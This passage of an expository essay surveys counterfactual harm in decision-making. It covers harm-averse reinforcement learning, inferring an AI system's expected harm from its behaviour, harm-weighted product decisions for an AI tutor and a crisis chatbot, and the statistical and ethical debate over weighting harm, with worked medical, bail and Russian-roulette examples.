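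reward at step t = outcome at step t − β × harm rate of the action at step t

The harm rate is the probability of harm at that step, compared with a reference action, among people in the same state. The system maximises the sum of these rewards, giving less weight to later ones. β plays the same role as λ, except that it penalises how often harm occurs and not how large it is. (A variant penalises the size.)

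In the paper's opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Giving everyone surgery at both stages yields a total outcome of 30, but surgery is worse than medication in half the cases. Using surgery only at the first stage yields 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

The algorithm learns from records in two stages:

1. For each state and action, estimate the average outcome and its spread. Assume that a person's outcomes under the action and the reference action follow a joint normal distribution with a chosen correlation ρ, and calculate the harm rate from it. Subtract β times the harm rate from each recorded outcome.
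2. Use the adjusted outcomes to train a model that predicts the total future reward of each action in each state. Repeat the training several times, so that information about later rewards feeds back into the predictions for earlier steps. Then choose the action with the highest prediction.

Developers can add the adjustment to other reinforcement-learning methods without redesigning them, because it happens before the learning. Li and colleagues also prove limits on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Those guarantees assume that the estimated harm rate approaches the true one as the data grow. That will happen only if ρ and the shape of the joint distribution are correct, and developers can't determine either from the data.

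They test the method on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. A computer generated the records to resemble real ones. Each month, the system chooses among four groups of drug combinations, one of which is the reference. The table shows the results with ρ = 0.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 38.3% |
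| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned, β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Learned, β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

Over all the values of β and ρ that Li and colleagues try, harm aversion lowers the harm rate by 51% to 76% and the outcome by 6% to 19%. They describe the outcome as comparable, but a 19% loss is large enough to matter. The policy that ignores harm has the same harm rate, 26.8%, whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1, which is odd because the formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ. The comparison therefore probably doesn't show how much the estimates would change if the assumed correlation were wrong.

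The definition also misses some delayed harms because it compares actions one step at a time. Suppose a worked solution raises a student's score by 5 points tonight but leaves her 10 points worse off tomorrow, whatever help she gets then, because she learned less. Tonight's comparison shows a benefit, and tomorrow's starts from her weaker position, so neither counts the lost 10 points as harm. She ends up 5 points behind with a recorded harm of zero. The lower total outcome still counts against the solution, so the system may avoid it, but β adds no weight to the loss. For products that can gradually make people less skilled or more isolated, it would be better to compare a whole course of actions with the whole default course.

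### What an AI system expects its actions to do

The estimates so far have been the developer's, but an AI system may also act as if it had its own. It would be useful to know whether the system expected to hurt people. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could infer about this from the system's behaviour.

One approach assumes that the system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. It also assumes that the system's predictions of what follows each action are accurate in the environment where the system is observed. The harm the system expects is then the expected harm calculated from its own causal model instead of the true one.

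Even under these generous assumptions, an observer can infer only a range for the system's expected harm. For outcomes with two values, this range matches the earlier bounds on harm from an experiment, for the same reason. The paper's formula gives the range for the share of people who do well under both actions, but its definition of harm leads to the earlier bounds. If a medical AI correctly predicts recovery rates of 49% with a drug and 21% without it, and prescribes the drug, the expected share of all patients who die because of the drug could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. The AI would make the same choice across this range, because harm in this sense doesn't affect which action maximises expected utility.

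We could learn more from the choices of a harm-averse system. If we knew that the system had λ = 2, its decision to prescribe would show that it expected a harm of at most 0.28/2 = 0.14. But we would have to know λ already, because a system that expects little harm can behave like one that gives harm no weight. The range also widens if the system's predictions are only roughly right or if it pursues something other than the utility that the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues see this as a reason to study the causal models inside AI systems as well as their behaviour.

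### Releasing, restricting, interrupting and asking

The same calculations apply to a company's ordinary product choices. For example, the AI tutor's solutions raise the pass rate from 10% to 60% among new students and lower it from 90% to 70% among experienced ones, and the two groups are the same size. The company can keep giving hints, release solutions to everyone, or release them only to new students. The figures in the table are for all students.

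| Policy | Change in pass rate | Students harmed | Clearly better than hints if | Clearly worse than hints if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions for everyone | +15 points | 10% to 20% | λ is below 0.75 | λ is above 1.5 |
| Solutions for new students only | +25 points | 0 to 5% | λ is below 5 | Never |

The company doesn't need to agree on λ to see that it should restrict the feature. Experienced students do worse on average with solutions, so not showing them solutions raises the pass rate and reduces harm. The decision would be harder in a context where the feature helped on average but could hurt many people, because it would then depend on λ.

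If the company can't agree on a value for λ, it can set a limit on harm and choose the best policy that meets it. Ben-Michael et al. and Li et al. show that such a limit corresponds to some weight on harm. If the limit is harm to 5% of students, the restricted version passes and the full release fails. The conformal method described earlier does something similar for shortlists. The company should fix λ or the limit before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always find a λ low enough to justify a release.

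Some features act only when a predicted risk is high enough, and harm aversion changes where to set the threshold. Suppose a chatbot can interrupt a conversation to show the number of a crisis line. The interruption is worth 20 points to a user in crisis and costs anyone else 1 point. If the user is in crisis with probability p, and the default is not to interrupt, the chatbot should interrupt when

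20p > (1 + λ) × (1 − p)

With λ = 0, the threshold is a probability of 4.8%. With λ = 2, it rises to 13%, so a chatbot designed to avoid harm leaves more people in crisis without help. Ben-Michael and colleagues note this bias towards inaction in their own setting, but the bias depends on which action is the default. If the operator has a duty to show the number, then staying silent is the action that can do harm, and with λ = 2 the chatbot should interrupt whenever the probability is above 1.6%. Raising λ therefore raises the threshold under the first default and lowers it under the second, and at λ = 2 the two thresholds differ by a factor of eight. The rule also requires p to be accurate, meaning that about 13% of the users given a probability of 13% really are in crisis.

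The chatbot or tutor could also ask the user before it acts. Suppose the app doesn't know which of the eight students in the first table are new to algebra, but would find out by asking. It could then give solutions to the four new students and hints to the others. Asking annoys every student, which counts as a loss of c points for each. The expected benefit is then 7.5 − c/2, because the new students still gain, and the expected harm is c/2, because the experienced students are annoyed and only get the hint they would have had anyway. The app should ask if this scores higher than both giving everyone a solution and giving everyone a hint without asking.

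| λ | Best choice without asking | Asking is worth it if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Solutions for everyone | 2.5 points |
| 2 | Solutions and hints tie | 3.75 points |
| 10 | Hints for everyone | 1.25 points |

A moderate aversion to harm makes the question more valuable, because the app can use the answer to avoid giving experienced students solutions that would hurt them. A very strong aversion makes it less valuable. If the app couldn't ask, it would give everyone a hint, which harms nobody, so the annoyance of the question becomes the main harm left to avoid. A designer who has a system ask for confirmation before every action makes the opposite mistake, by giving that annoyance no weight. The app could ask once and use the answer for the whole term.

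## Whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions

Giving harm extra weight, as Richens and colleagues propose, can mean choosing an action that leaves people worse off on average. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Causing someone a loss is worse than failing to prevent an equal loss.
2. Whether an action caused a loss depends on both of a person's potential outcomes, the one under the action and the one under the default.
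3. Decision-makers should act on this difference, even at some cost in average outcomes.
4. They can estimate harm well enough to act on it.

Mueller and Pearl argue that counterfactual harm should guide medical decisions. As Dawid and Senn summarise it, a doctor should ideally give a drug only to patients who would recover with it but not without it. The drug is wasted on patients whose outcome it doesn't change, and it harms those who would have recovered only without it. Doctors can't tell these patients apart in advance, so Mueller and Pearl judge a treatment by its probabilities of benefit and harm.

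Their main example is the invented drug trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, where data on patients' own choices showed that the drug kills 21% of men and no women. The average effects are the same for both sexes, so a doctor who knew only those would treat men and women alike. Koch and Imai point out in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2026) that an ordinary A/B test would also miss the difference.

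### Causing a loss and failing to prevent one

Supporters often defend the extra weight on harm with the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Mikhaeil (2026) argues in *The Application Matters* that the maxim can't justify this weight. The maxim doesn't appear in the Hippocratic Oath, and a history he cites traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Taken literally, it would rule out every effective drug, because only inert drugs are certain to harm no one.

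The Hippocratic writings tell physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this as a commitment to the individual patient, which has little to do with how harms and benefits are weighted in a calculation about a population. Modern medical ethics also expects patients to weigh benefits against risks by their own values. Mikhaeil concludes that statisticians should estimate the benefits and risks as accurately as they can, leave the choice to the patient and doctor, and put more effort into reducing unequal access to care.

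This undermines the appeal to medical tradition, but people don't need Hippocrates to believe that killing is worse than letting die. A patient who wants to weigh benefits against risks might also want to know the probability of harm. Mikhaeil's argument works better against a hospital or company that uses the same λ, the extra weight on harm, for everybody.

A reader commenting on Mikhaeil's post objects to the moral premise itself, comparing the extra weight on harm to omission bias, the tendency to mind harms from acting more than harms from failing to act. Suppose a vaccine kills 2 people in every 100,000 and saves 5 others. Someone who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would reject it, because 3 × 2 is more than 5. But anyone who didn't know which group they would be in should want the vaccine, since it lowers everyone's risk of death.

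Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, suggest resisting such a policy because it can reduce people's control over their own lives. That is a good reason to ask for consent but a weaker reason for λ, because forcing a treatment on people would reduce their control even if it harmed nobody.

### Whether there is a fact about the other outcome

Dawid and Senn reject the idea that each patient has two predetermined outcomes, one with treatment and one without. They think it makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that follows. Even then, the idea is hard to reconcile with a doctor freely deciding whether to treat, or with events that affect the patient after treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud likewise object that we have no direct evidence that people divide into those a treatment would save, those it would kill and those it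 wouldn't affect.

The earlier work by Watson and Beckers showed that a trial gives the same bounds on harm whether or not each person's outcomes are settled in advance, so this objection doesn't change the bounds. But it can change what they mean morally, as Gelman and Mikhaeil show with an example about Russian roulette.

### Russian roulette

Someone who has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun can switch to a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet, so switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7 and is obviously the right choice. The table gives the results for two ways of pairing the outcomes.

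| | Independent outcomes | Perfectly aligned outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with either gun | 30/42 | 35/42 |
| Dies with either gun | 1/42 | 6/42 |
| Saved by switching | 6/42 | 1/42 |
| Killed by switching | 5/42 | 0 |
| Saved minus twice killed | −4/42 | +1/42 |

If the outcomes are independent, the probability that switching kills the player is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the probability that it saves her is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. Someone who counts killing twice as heavily as saving (λ = 1) would keep the more dangerous gun. So would anyone with λ above 0.2, because switching lowers her probability of death by only 1/42, and the probability that it kills her is five times as large.

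In the last column, a single spin of a pointer decides both outcomes. The six-chamber gun kills if the pointer lands in one sixth of the dial, and the seven-chamber gun kills if it lands in a slightly smaller area within that sixth. Anyone who would survive the first gun would also survive the second, so switching harms nobody and is worthwhile at any λ. Each gun's death rate is the same in both columns, so a record of deaths could never show which column was right.

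Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the extra weight on harm but change the order of the calculation. They first work out the player's chance of survival with each gun, then compare the two. Her chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42. Nobody's chance of survival falls, so there is no harm to penalise. They halve gains instead of doubling losses, so the switch scores +1/84.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't apply this remedy everywhere. Suppose an antidote to a deadly snakebite fails only in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, while a new antidote fails only in the 1/7 with another, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns with independent outcomes. But here, 5 in every 42 people have genes that mean they would die with the new antidote but survive with the old one. They accept that a doctor who gives harm extra weight might keep the old antidote.

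In a third example, a company will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. If it intervenes, it will instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. The numbers determine each customer's outcome in advance, as genes do, but the two groups don't differ in any way that matters. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat this case like the gun example. So the modeller has to decide which differences between people matter, as well as which are luck.

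Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, object that the remedy has no unique form. If y₀ and y₁ are 1 for survival and 0 for death with the old and new guns, a player's utility from switching could be

½ × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁)

This formula equals ½ if switching saves her, −1 if it kills her and 0 otherwise, as under the original rule. But with survival chances of 5/6 and 6/7 it gives −1/21, so by this formula she should keep the six-chamber gun. Another formula that agrees with the original rule for definite outcomes gives a positive score. Someone with only a table of payoffs couldn't choose between the formulas.

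They also show that with two actions, comparing chances in this way generally leads to the same decision as an ordinary utility, so the asymmetry that motivated the rule disappears. This holds if everyone has the same chances, but if chances vary between people, as with the snakebite antidotes, some people's chances fall and the extra weight matters again. To use the remedy for the AI tutor, the company would have to decide how much of a student's result is luck and how much reflects something lasting about the student, which it wouldn't learn from its A/B tests.

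### Accepting fewer recoveries

Dawid and Senn object mainly on ethical grounds. Among patients who look alike to the doctor, giving everyone the treatment with the higher recovery rate produces the most recoveries, so a rule that ever recommends something else must lose lives. In the invented trial, suppose a doctor counts harm three times as heavily as benefit and is deciding whether to give a man the drug without knowing whether he would choose it himself. The benefit of 0.49 is less than the weighted harm of 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, so she withholds the drug. If she does the same for every such man, 21% recover instead of 49%.

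Sarvet and Stensrud make the same point about public policy, and the arithmetic is correct. Supporters of the extra weight can accept it, because their premise is that saving more people doesn't always justify killing some. We accept that premise in the case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save two others. But that victim gains nothing from the surgeon's policy, whereas every man in the trial more than doubles his chance of recovery by taking the drug. A doctor who withholds the drug to avoid harming him denies him a gamble he would probably want to take.

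The doctor can do much better by asking each man what he would choose, as the table shows.

| Policy for 100 men | Recover | Killed by the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the drug | 21 | 0 |
| Everybody gets the drug | 49 | 21 |
| Each man gets what he would choose | 70 | 0 |

A doctor doesn't need to give harm special weight to reach the last row. The drug helps only men who would choose it and harms only men who would avoid it, so a doctor who maximises recoveries in each group will make the right decision. Dawid and Senn agree that learning a patient's preference would improve decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue from Mueller and Pearl's own examples that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The two sides still disagree about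 the man whose preference the doctor doesn't know.

Koch and colleagues reply that a recommendation can be absurd in one setting and reasonable in another. They apply the numbers from the Russian roulette example to a judge who can release people before trial or require cash bail. In their example, 5/6 of those released commit no new crime, compared with 6/7 of those on bail. If each person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who cares more about harm the state causes than about crimes it fails to prevent could reasonably prefer release, even though bail lowers the rearrest rate.

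Many people would agree with that judge, but perhaps for the simpler reason that bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or goes to jail because they can't. If that burden is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, an ordinary utility also favours release, and the judge needn't know how the two outcomes are related. Koch and colleagues note that an ordinary utility with a large enough penalty for switching guns would likewise recommend the six-chamber gun. So the recommendation in the bail example looks reasonable, but the example doesn't show that counterfactual harm is the reason.

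### Consistency and the axioms of choice

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that utilities that depend on what didn't happen lead to incoherent choices. They compare a 60% chance of winning $100 with a two-stage lottery, in which the player has a 50% chance of winning $100 at once and otherwise gets a 20% chance of winning it. Both give a 60% chance overall, but someone who takes 10% off the value for uncertainty at each stage values the one-stage lottery at 0.54 and the two-stage lottery at 0.531.

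The standard test of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered someone choosing between prospects, meaning sets of outcomes with their probabilities, and proposed four axioms:

- **Completeness:** She can compare any two prospects.
- **Transitivity:** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** If she prefers A to B, she still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third prospect.
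- **Continuity:** If she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

Her choices satisfy all four exactly when she acts as if she were maximising the average of some utility.

Koch and colleagues apply this theorem to a larger set of outcomes, in which each outcome includes what would have happened under every action. Dying because of a drug is then a different outcome from dying of a disease that the drug couldn't cure, and preferring one to the other is no more inconsistent than preferring apples to pears. They conclude that someone can satisfy all four axioms while giving harm extra weight.

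This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone should care about the extra outcomes. Koch and colleagues state a fifth axiom, under which two prospects are equally good if they have the same action, the same context and the same probabilities of what actually happens. Anyone who accepts all five axioms must use an ordinary utility. Dawid and Senn in effect accept the fifth axiom, while Mueller and Pearl reject it.

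Evidence suggests that people care about outcomes they missed. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If u is the utility of money and u(0) = 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second requires u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000). Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret can explain both choices. But the fact that people feel regret doesn't settle whether a hospital should consider it when making decisions.

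### A circle of tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud argue that comparing treatments by the number of people they harm can give a doctor circular preferences. They add a third treatment, weak antibiotics, to their example of patients with latent tuberculosis, where outcomes range from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure).

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 score 1, 5/6 score 4 | 3.5 |
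| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 score 2, 1/2 score 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 score 3, 1/6 score 6 | 3.5 |

The bounds from trials are narrow enough to compare each pair.

| Switch | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

A doctor who makes every switch that benefits at least as many patients as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. She goes in a circle because her baseline changes with each switch, and because she counts patients without considering how much each gains or loses.

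Suppose she always compares with no treatment. Strong antibiotics then benefit at least as many people as they harm, and weak antibiotics harm more than they benefit, so the order is strong, none, weak. If strong antibiotics are the default, the order is weak, strong, none, and if weak antibiotics are the default, it is none, weak, strong. Strong antibiotics may tie with a treatment next to them in each order. Fixing the default removes the circularity because each treatment then has one score, but the ranking depends on which default she chooses.

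Counting the size of losses also removes the circle, even if the default changes at each step. Suppose the doctor switches treatments only if the average gain T is greater than λH, where H is the expected harm of the switch. All three treatments have an average score of 3.5, so T is zero for every switch and she never switches.

The same is true whatever the scores, provided that each patient has one outcome under each treatment. Every switch she makes raises the average score, so she can never return to where she began. Her choices are also transitive. If she would switch from A to B and from B to C, she would switch directly from A to C, because the average gains add up and

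H(A to C) ≤ H(A to B) + H(B to C)

This holds because a patient's loss in moving from A to C can't exceed the sum of her losses in moving from A to B and from B to C. The circle is therefore an objection to choosing between treatments by the probability of harm, but not to choosing by expected harm.

Treatments can also rank differently by the share of patients harmed than by expected harm. If no treatment is the default and outcomes are independent, weak antibiotics harm 69% of patients and strong ones harm 42%. But each patient harmed loses only one point with weak antibiotics, compared with two with strong ones, so the expected harm is 0.69 points for weak antibiotics and 0.83 for strong ones.

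Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that their circle arises because counting people treats small and large losses alike. They prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent order. But the order depends on the utility scale, and they note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

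Koch and colleagues reply that the doctor should make one choice among three treatments instead of three choices between two. For example, she could score each treatment by how many of the other two it beats in the same patient. If outcomes are independent, the average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones, so the ranking has no circle. However, if weak antibiotics didn't exist, strong ones would beat no treatment in 7 out of 12 patients, and the doctor would choose them instead. Her choice between no treatment and strong antibiotics would therefore depend on whether a third treatment existed, even though she wouldn't use it.

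### What data can identify

The last premise is that decision-makers can estimate harm well enough. Dawid and Senn think the assumptions behind Mueller and Pearl's method almost never hold in medicine, because the method requires patients in a trial to be like those in hospital records. In the arthritis study TARGET, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, yet the patients in the two parts differed at the start, and so did the results for those on lumiracoxib. If patients differ this much between two parts of one study, they probably differ more between a trial and a set of hospital records.

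A doctor who uses only average effects also has to apply a trial's results to different patients, but her task is easier because she only needs to know which treatment is better on average. She can get the size of the effect wrong and still choose correctly, while someone who weighs harm against benefit needs to know the size of each.

Koch and Imai take another approach, and ask which counterfactual losses an analyst can use without knowing how people's outcomes go together. (A loss here is a negative utility, so lower is better.) They prove that, with no hidden causes and every action possible in every context, data identify the difference in average loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it has the form

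loss of action d = Σₖ wₖ(d, Y(k)) + c

Y(k) is the person's outcome under action k. The term wₖ can depend on that outcome and the chosen action, but not on any other outcome. The remaining term, c, can depend on all the outcomes together but not on the chosen action, so it cancels when we compare policies.

Giving extra weight to harm breaks this condition. If 1 means survival and 0 means death, a treatment harms someone who would survive without it but dies with it. In that case Y(0) × (1 − Y(1)) equals 1, and this product depends on both outcomes. The loss is additive only if killing someone and failing to save someone count equally (λ = 0), or if monotonicity is assumed, which works only because it rules out harm altogether.

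An additive loss can still include regret. Suppose a doctor counts a loss of 1 if the patient dies, and a further loss of r if the patient would have survived under the other action. With two actions, the outcome under the other action is Y(0) + Y(1) − Y(d), so

loss = 1 − Y(d) + r × {Y(0) + Y(1) − Y(d)} = 1 − (1 + r) × Y(d) + r × {Y(0) + Y(1)}

The final term is the same whatever the doctor does, so she minimises her loss by choosing the action with the higher survival rate. In the invented drug trial with r = 1, the average loss is 0.51 + 0.21 = 0.72 with the drug and 0.79 + 0.49 = 1.28 without it. The gap of 0.56 is twice the average effect. Koch and Imai prove that with two actions, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss. An analyst who wants harm to change the decision must therefore rely on bounds or further assumptions.

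With three actions, regret can change the decision even though data identify the average loss. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release someone before trial, release them under supervision or detain them. The following numbers are invented. A new crime adds 100 to the loss, supervision adds 36, and detention adds 38 but prevents all crime. The judge adds another 10 for each more lenient decision that would also have prevented a crime. Half of those released without supervision commit no crime.

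| Decision | Loss if 50% commit no crime under supervision | Loss if 90% commit no crime under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 50 | 50 |
| Supervise | 91 | 51 |
| Detain | 48 | 52 |

When supervision is useless, the judge should detain people, at a loss of 38 + 5 + 5 = 48. When supervision works well, she would more often regret detaining someone who only needed supervision, so the loss from detention rises to 38 + 5 + 9 = 52 and release becomes the best choice. An ordinary loss could not produce this switch from detention to release, because the costs and outcomes of those two decisions have not changed.

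Koch and Imai say that such losses capture how difficult a decision was as well as how well it turned out. But releasing people without supervision because supervision has improved is odd, and being identifiable from data doesn't make a loss a good guide to decisions. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented is closer to what most people mean by causing harm. Data can't identify that penalty, because it depends on the same person's outcomes both with and without supervision.

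### How much better an ideal doctor could do

The bounds on harm are useful even if we give harm no extra weight. In *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, Shahn and Stensrud (2026) imagine an ideal doctor who treats everyone who would benefit and nobody who would be harmed. Compared with treating everybody, she saves exactly the people whom the treatment would have killed, so the probability of harm is the most that any doctor could add to the recovery rate by choosing patients well.

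In the invented drug trial, 49% of patients recover if everyone gets the drug, and harm is at most 21%, so no doctor could get more than 70% of patients to recover. Letting men choose for themselves reaches that limit. Harm is zero for women, so no doctor could do better than giving them all the drug.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that adapts its actions to the user. If the AI tutor gives everyone solutions, 65% of students pass and between 10% and 20% are harmed. Perfect personalisation could therefore raise the pass rate to between 75% and 85%. Giving solutions only to new students already achieves 75%, so the company can gain at most 10 percentage points by learning more about its students. If luck partly determines who passes, even perfect personalisation might gain less.

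Shahn and Stensrud also ask when a patient should trust a doctor who disagrees with a trial. Suppose treating everyone raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points compared with treating no one, while doctors' usual decisions raise it by only 5. If no doctor does worse than treating no one, at most 5/25 = 20% of patients can have a doctor whose judgement does at least as well as treating everyone. At most 17% can have a doctor who does better than treating everyone by 5 points or more, and this limit falls to 10% if doctors usually treat 79% of patients. The calculation assumes that doctors with different approaches see similar patients, which they admit is unlikely to be exactly true.

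### What each side concedes

Dawid and Senn accept that if doctors could perfectly predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, they should treat the patients who would benefit. They dispute only what doctors should do when they can't, which they regard as every realistic case. They call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided" and say that nobody should use it in practice. Sarvet and Stensrud are milder: they accept that the choice of utility is highly subjective, and ask that researchers and decision-makers understand the consequences of each approach.

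Gelman and Mikhaeil allow that "first, do no harm" might be valuable enough to society to justify some objectively bad decisions, just as we enforce laws that sometimes give unjust results. In his later post, Mikhaeil concedes that the intuition about Russian roulette may show only that people don't give harm extra weight in that setting.

Koch and colleagues concede that data generally can't identify the average of a utility that gives harm extra weight, and that bounds may fail to produce a recommendation, especially when there are many treatments. They also say that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers which utility to adopt. That leaves the doctor, judge or company making the decision to choose the weight on harm, although the people who bear the harm may prefer a different weight.
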